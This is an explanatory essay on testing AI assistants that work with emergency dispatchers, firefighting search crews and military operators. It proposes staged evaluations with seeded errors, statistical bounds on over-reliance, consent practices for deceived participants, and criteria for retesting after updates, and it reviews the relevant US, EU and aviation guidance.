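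The University of Washington is now evaluating the prompts. Sayre belonged to its emergency medicine department when the Copenhagen trial appeared, so the results will be more convincing if the evaluators are independent of him. The evaluators would need to report how often dispatchers follow the prompts, how often the prompts are right, and what happens to the patients, separately for different groups of callers. Some experts want the city to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. That seems reasonable, because dispatchers managed without them until 2023 and nobody has shown that they help callers.

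Neighbouring Snohomish County has taken a different approach with an assistant called Cora, which began listening to emergency calls there in 2026, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. Cora displays check marks to confirm that the dispatcher has collected the necessary information. It doesn't speak to callers or suggest where to send them.

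This could catch a forgotten question, but a wrong check mark might stop a dispatcher from asking one. If Cora checked off ten items per call and each check mark were right 99 per cent of the time, about one call in ten would contain a mistake. The mistake could be hard to notice, because the dispatcher would assume that a checked item needed no further questions.

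## How should a team and its AI be tested before lives depend on them?

The Copenhagen software had done well on recordings, but these couldn't show how dispatchers would respond to its alerts. Staged calls in a simulator might have shown that before the software was used on real calls.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that military testing has similarly concentrated on how well equipment performs and neglected how its integration with operators may change that performance. A search team therefore needs tests of both the AI and the crew working with it.

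### Five stages

A fire service could test its AI in five stages and move to the next only if the results are good enough. No official body prescribes this sequence, and the stopping points below are proposals. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), is the nearest official counterpart. It separates tests of the AI model, of the system around it, of how well the AI helps people make decisions, and of realistic missions.

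| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: the AI processes recorded radio traffic and video | How often it gets words, speakers and rooms right in each condition | How a crew would respond | In any condition, it misses or reverses more urgent messages than the service allows |
| Simulator: a crew works with the AI while testers add errors | Which errors the crew follows, and what it overlooks when the AI is silent | The effects of heat, exhaustion and danger | Crews with the AI overlook more casualties than crews without it |
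| Live exercise: the crew searches a smoke-filled training building | Whether checks survive physical stress, and how the crew copes when the AI fails | Behaviour in mortal danger | A crew skips a required check, or loses track of its members when the AI stops |
| Shadow mode: the AI runs on real incidents, but the crew doesn't receive its output | Error rates and the number of messages in real work | Reliance, because nobody hears the AI | Error rates are clearly worse than in replay |
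| Restricted use: a few crews use the AI for a few tasks | Habits that take weeks to form | Performance on tasks that remain off limits | Anyone acts on a false message in a way that could have cost a life |

The replay needs recordings the developers have never used, because software tends to do better on material it has learned from. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the US Department of Defense's operational tests of AI, requires an independent set of test data that testers don't share with developers. The AI should also receive each recording at normal speed, because if it can process the whole file at once, it can use later words to interpret earlier ones, which it couldn't do during a fire. It should run on the equipment crews will carry, since shrinking a model to fit a smaller computer may change how it performs.

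In a simulator, a crew can reply when the AI asks, "Room two searched?", which the people on a replayed recording can't do. Testers can also add seeded errors, which are mistakes they deliberately put into the AI's output to see whether the team catches them. The best source of seeded errors is the mistakes the AI made during replay, because crews will have to catch the same kind later. Mistakes that testers invent may be too obvious.

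The simulator should resemble the building used for the live exercise. In research with soldiers, Mezzacappa and colleagues started with a live exercise and used information from it to set up a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. If a fire crew does worse in the real building than in a virtual copy of it, heat and effort are more likely explanations than an unfamiliar layout.

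In shadow mode, the AI encounters real radio faults and accents, but few maydays. If a service has 12 maydays in a year and the AI detects all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 22 per cent (the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound). Most of the evidence that it detects maydays reliably therefore has to come from simulated ones in the earlier stages of testing.

Shadow mode also creates a dilemma if the AI detects a trapped resident whom the crew has overlooked. Nobody knows yet how far to trust the AI, but few people would defend keeping the detection from the crew. An officer outside the building could watch the AI's output and ask the crew to search again when it shows a possible casualty. A false alarm would then lead to one extra search. Analysts would need to count these incidents separately, because the officer's requests would change what the crew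 did.

For restricted use, the service could begin with the radio log and a display that suggests which room to search first, while people still enter every room. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* likewise recommends that armed forces introduce AI in phases. Once the AI is used at real fires, testers must stop planting errors, since a false message could kill someone. They can then study only the errors the AI makes on its own.

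### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose a service wants evidence that crews almost never act on a false "no one seen". If p is the true chance that a crew acts on one, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

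If a crew acts on none of 300 seeded errors, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. The bound rises to 1.6 per cent if a crew acts on one of them and to 2.1 per cent if there are two such failures.

Waiting for the AI to make 300 errors on its own would take much longer. If 2 per cent of its messages contain errors, the crews would have to hear 15,000 messages. At one message every 30 seconds, that is 125 hours on the radio, or 500 searches of 15 minutes each.

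The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and errors given to the same team are not. A careful leader may catch all ten of hers, while a trusting one misses most of his. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of errors by a "design effect":

Effective number = total errors / [1 + (errors per team − 1) × correlation]

A correlation of 0 would mean that a team's response to one error tells testers nothing about its response to the next, and 1 would mean that its responses are always the same. With ten errors in each of 30 teams and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 300 errors then count as about 107, and a clean result gives a bound of only 2.8 per cent. Here is how the same 300 errors would count if testers divided them differently:

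| Teams | Errors per team | Effective number | Upper bound if no team fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 5 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 30 | 10 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 6.8% |

Adding teams lowers the bound much more than giving each team more errors. At this correlation, one team can't count as more than five independent trials, however many errors it receives, so 30 teams can't bring the bound below 2 per cent. Testers would need 84 teams, with ten errors each, to reach 1 per cent.

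The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and a test in which no team fails can't confirm it, because there are no differences between teams from which to estimate a correlation. Testers could look at how much teams varied in a pilot study with harder errors, and should choose a cautious value before the main test.

Whether 2.8 per cent is good enough depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 2 per cent of its messages are false and the crew acts on 2.8 per cent of those, the crew acts on about one false message in every 1,800 messages it receives. At 30 messages per search, that happens about once every 60 searches. With a bound of 1 per cent, it would happen about once every 167 searches. Either rate might be tolerable for false warnings of weak floors, but not for false reports that a room is empty.

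Seeding too many errors also spoils the test. If 10 of the 30 messages in a search are false, the crew will soon notice and start checking everything, so it will look more careful than it would be with an AI that is usually right. Spreading the 10 errors over five searches reduces this problem but takes five times as long.

### An exercise for the search team

The third stage could test 60 crews of four trained firefighters. Testers would choose 30 crews at random to work with the AI, and the other 30 would search the same building without it. Each crew would make five 15-minute searches over several days, with dummies in different places each time.

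A crew with the AI hears roughly 150 messages, ten of which testers have made false. In each search, testers also withhold one message about a casualty or hazard that the AI has detected. Crews with and without the AI face the same five hidden dangers, so testers can measure how much crews take the AI's silence as a sign of safety.

A crew needs a fair chance to catch each false message:

| False message | Evidence within reach | Good response |
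|---|---|---|
| "No one seen, room two", when a dummy lies behind the bed | A searcher can enter and feel behind the bed | Search the room |
| "Stairwell two open", when artificial smoke fills it | The firefighter at the stairs can see the smoke | Contradict the AI on the channel |
| The AI reports that one searcher has left, when it was another | The leader can call both by name | Confirm who is still inside |
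| "Weak floor ahead", when the floor is sound | The searcher can tap it | Test the floor and carry on |

The exercise also needs some true messages that sound surprising, because otherwise a crew could score well by rejecting anything unexpected. Including both true and false messages lets testers calculate d′ as well as the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

Testers should use a real AI and alter its output just before it reaches the radio. Anyone who publishes the results should say that the system was real but some of its errors were scripted.

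Failures begin in the third search, when the AI's messages arrive 40 seconds late, so a searcher may hear about a room after he has left it. In the fourth, one helmet camera freezes and the AI keeps reporting from the last picture. In the fifth, the AI stops working halfway through and sends no alert. Testers record how long the crew takes to notice each failure. After the last failure, they ask the leader where everyone is and which rooms a person has searched, and compare her answers with those of leaders who never had the AI.

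The test of losing the AI comes last because dependence takes time to develop. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes a 2026 exercise in the Mojave Desert in which soldiers used a new command platform in staged combat. Connection problems temporarily cut some of them off from parts of the platform. Others had kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their tablets. Such soldiers may cope well with a failure in the first week, but after six months they may no longer keep the whiteboards as a backup.

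To study stress, testers run three of the five searches with artificial smoke, loud alarms and a limited air supply, and the other two in clear air without a time limit. They vary the order between crews so the late failures don't always happen under the same conditions. After each search, everyone rates their fear and effort separately. Testers also compare each firefighter's heart rate during the search with their heart rate when they crawl the same route with nothing to search for. If neither the ratings nor the heart rates rise in the harder searches, the exercise hasn't tested the crew under stress.

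Instructors who know the plan stay near the crew and can stop the exercise with a word that everyone knows means a real emergency. They use a separate channel in case the AI is talking on the main one. No seeded message should concern a real danger. For example, testers may lie about a dummy behind a bed, but not about the way out if a real fire starts.

The debriefing begins with each firefighter privately listing the messages he doubted and what he did about them, before anyone learns which were false. This distinguishes someone who believed a false report from someone who doubted it but kept quiet. The crew then watches the footage with the testers and must be told how many errors the testers added. Otherwise, ten seeded errors in 150 messages, on top of a natural rate of 2 per cent, would make the AI seem more than four times as unreliable as it is.

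Even with 240 firefighters, the exercise could miss a moderate harm. If crews without the AI find 80 per cent of the hidden dangers and crews with it find 60 per cent, the exercise has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, again assuming a correlation of 0.2. It would need about 105 crews in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be a poor reason to proceed. The service should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, then check whether the results rule out a larger one. Few services could spare this many people, so several would probably have to pool their crews.

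### What may testers hide from participants?

Crews may be more alert than usual if they know that testers will falsify messages, but if they aren't told, they haven't agreed to the deception. British researchers faced a version of this problem in October 2025, when military medics took part in simulated mass-casualty scenarios at bases in Colchester and Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes the trial, which used methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme.

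For this programme, Turek (2024), who writes for DARPA, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. DARPA (2022) planned to score how closely an algorithm's decisions match a person's, hoping the score would predict trust. The British researchers first used desktop scenarios to record each participant's priorities, such as whether to treat a victim before an injured attacker, and then moved to virtual reality. There, a real AI imitated a lead medic whose priorities were either like or unlike the participant's. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

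Dstl gave no results when it described the trial in March 2026, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that analysis was still under way. The American evaluators of the same programme have presented results from a separate group of 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports that trust was higher when the AI's decisions resembled the participant's own, but resemblance accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust (correlations of 0.22 and 0.23). It had a stronger effect on choices. Participants who were willing to delegate chose an AI matched to their priorities over an unmatched one in 85 per cent of forced choices.

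None of this measures over-reliance, because the researchers chose dilemmas with no correct answer. A firefighter may delegate to an AI that would search the bedrooms in the same order he would, but that agreement gives him no reason to believe the AI when it reports a bedroom empty.

In I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, Turek describes a plan to show triage professionals decisions from humans and algorithms without revealing which were which. Hiding the source is scientifically sound because it keeps their general opinions of AI from affecting their choices. But medics in the field will know that they are delegating to a machine, so their choices in a blind test may differ from what they would do there. Researchers could reveal the source and ask again to see how much knowing it changes people's answers. This would take a few more minutes.

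Withholding a detail differs from telling a lie. Participants who agree in advance to judge decisions that may come from people or machines have accepted not knowing the source, but those who believe that every decision comes from a person haven't had the chance to object. The search team's testers could announce that some messages will be wrong, that they have altered a few, and that they won't identify these until the debriefing. This warning would probably make crews somewhat more careful, so the exercise might underestimate over-reliance. However, the warning is fairly realistic, because a responsible service would also warn its crews about errors before giving them the AI.

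Firefighters and soldiers may also find it hard to refuse a test that their superiors want. Someone outside the chain of command should ask for their consent and let them withdraw their data after they learn about the seeded errors. Supervisors should receive results only for groups of crews, without names. If firefighters expect their next appraisal to mention a false report that fooled them, they have a strong reason to check reports far more than they normally would.

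### What did the US Air Force measure?

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which serving military personnel work with real AI tools from competing developers in simulated battles. The tools recommend plans on a screen and don't join a shared radio channel. After the first experiment in 2025, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) claimed that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decisions.

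In the second experiment, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, according to Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* reports more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, an average of more than 300 per problem, with accuracy similar to people's. An officer would need 50 minutes to review 300 options at ten seconds each, so in practice the officer has to trust the software's choice of which to show first.

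The third experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these figures for the plans:

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Viable and tactically valid plans | 48% | 97% for the best software |

The comparison favours the AI because it compares the best software with typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reports more cautiously that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the people. Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points would be impressive if it also appeared outside a simulation.

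Published accounts of DASH describe speed, quality and workload, but don't report how often operators accepted a bad plan from the AI. Henley writes that trust steadily increased and supports this with comments from participants. One officer said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Whether it should have depends on whether she found and corrected the plans' shortcomings.

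Accurate software makes it harder to measure how well operators catch bad plans. If 97 per cent of plans are valid, an operator who reviews 100 of them will see only about three bad ones, so testers would have to insert more.

Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, said his team saw no hallucinations (invented content) in the third experiment, but he didn't say how many outputs the team had checked closely enough to notice one. If it checked 100 and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

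ExecutiveGov reports that researchers collected workload data in a later experiment in 2026, and that the laboratory's Elizabeth Frost said good human-machine teaming could free up operators' attention. Workload data can't show whether operators use that attention to check the AI's plans, though, and they might check less and turn to something else. Air Force testers could find out by inserting flawed plans into the software that all of the competing applications run through. The government owns that software, so the testers wouldn't need any developer's help.

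### What official guidance requires

The Pentagon's manual is the most specific about the people using the AI. It requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the AI does, including when it leaves the conditions it can handle, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. A seeded-error exercise would be one way to do this, although the manual doesn't prescribe one or limit how many errors a team may follow.

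However, the manual as issued in December 2024 doesn't apply to generative AI, which composes its own text or speech. Voice software that only turns commands into actions, such as Anura, may fall within the manual, but a system that follows a conversation and decides what to say about it probably doesn't, which is a serious gap for an AI teammate. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers earlier tests during development, lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as critical areas, but it also leaves generative AI largely to future editions.

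The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove people or greatly reduce their involvement. A search team's AI leaves all four people in place, so the guidebook's central problem is different, but its advice to evaluate systems repeatedly is still useful.

The centre for calibrated trust, which the Pentagon set up with Carnegie Mellon University, addresses reliance more directly. The university's *SEI and DoD center to ensure trustworthiness in AI systems* explains that the centre had no established standards for measuring calibrated trust when it began work. Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice published its guidebook in April 2025. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), the guidebook makes recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, emphasising the system's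 trustworthiness and the operator's trust. A fire service could borrow methods from the guidebook, but would have to adapt them from weapons to an AI that speaks over the radio.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. The Act treats AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services as high-risk, and exempts systems built solely for military use. It is less clear how the Act would classify an AI that advises firefighters inside a building.

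The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person as part of a team. It divides teaming into cooperation, in which the AI helps with a person's task in a predefined way, and collaboration, in which both share an understanding of the situation and adjust to each other. The search team's AI would be close to collaboration, which calls for more evidence about human factors.

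| Guidance | Main subject | What it offers the search team | What it lacks for the search team |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manual on operational testing | AI in military systems | Tests of whether users notice and handle unexpected behaviour | Coverage of generative AI |
| US guidebook on developmental testing | AI under development | Early tests of calibrated trust and teaming | Full treatment of generative AI |
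| Guidebook from the centre for calibrated trust | Autonomous weapons | Attention to both trustworthiness and operators' trust | A focus on shared radio channels |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk AI | A duty to counter automation bias and allow override | A measure of whether oversight works |
| European aviation guidance | Machine learning in aviation | A distinction between assistance and teaming | Conditions like those in a fire |

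An override button would meet part of the European requirement, but it does little if nobody notices that the AI is wrong. The American manual comes closer to testing whether people notice. A service could use both by taking its list of necessary controls from the AI Act, then planting errors in an exercise and counting how often crews use the controls in time.

### When does an update require retesting?

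Test results apply to the version of the AI that the crew used. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on developmental testing that frequent changes make it hard to generalise from one test to the next. Its manual on operational testing requires programme managers to set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs more tests, and to watch for changes in the system or its surroundings. The manual gives new sensors and data feeds as examples of changes that may call for new measurements.

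The manual leaves the exact criteria to each programme. For the search team, these would be reasonable:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A security patch that leaves the AI models alone | Automated replay, to confirm that the output is the same |
| A new or retrained speech or vision model | Full replay, then the simulator if the pattern of errors differs |
| New wording, a new voice or new rules about when to speak | Simulator, because crews may respond differently |
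| A new radio, microphone or camera | Replay with recordings from the new equipment, then shadow mode |
| A new city or type of building | Replay with local recordings, then shadow mode |
| A new task | All five stages |

A new version of the AI needs retesting even if it is more accurate. For example, the old version might get 100 of 1,000 recorded messages wrong and the new one only 60. If 30 of those 60 are messages that the old version got right, the crew has to learn to catch 30 errors it hasn't met before. Testers should therefore report new errors separately and look first at any that involve a mayday, the word "not" or a room with someone in it.

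A service can't assemble 60 crews every time a developer releases a new model. It could keep one version in use for six months and test several changes together, but security patches are harder to postpone. The Army continuously updates and patches the platform that Axios saw in the desert, and scans each application's code before allowing it into use. These scans can catch enemy tampering, but not a harmless-looking change that makes the AI announce rooms more confidently.

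The old version of the AI should stay available. The Department of Defense requires test organisations to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem. In the search team's safer mode, the AI might keep the radio log but stop reporting on rooms. Crews should practise making the switch, and everyone on the channel needs to know which version is running.

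Testing is harder if the AI runs in a supplier's data centre, because the supplier could replace the model overnight. The contract should fix the version and guarantee notice of any change. If the model changes without notice, the service should return the AI to shadow mode until it has repeated the replay.
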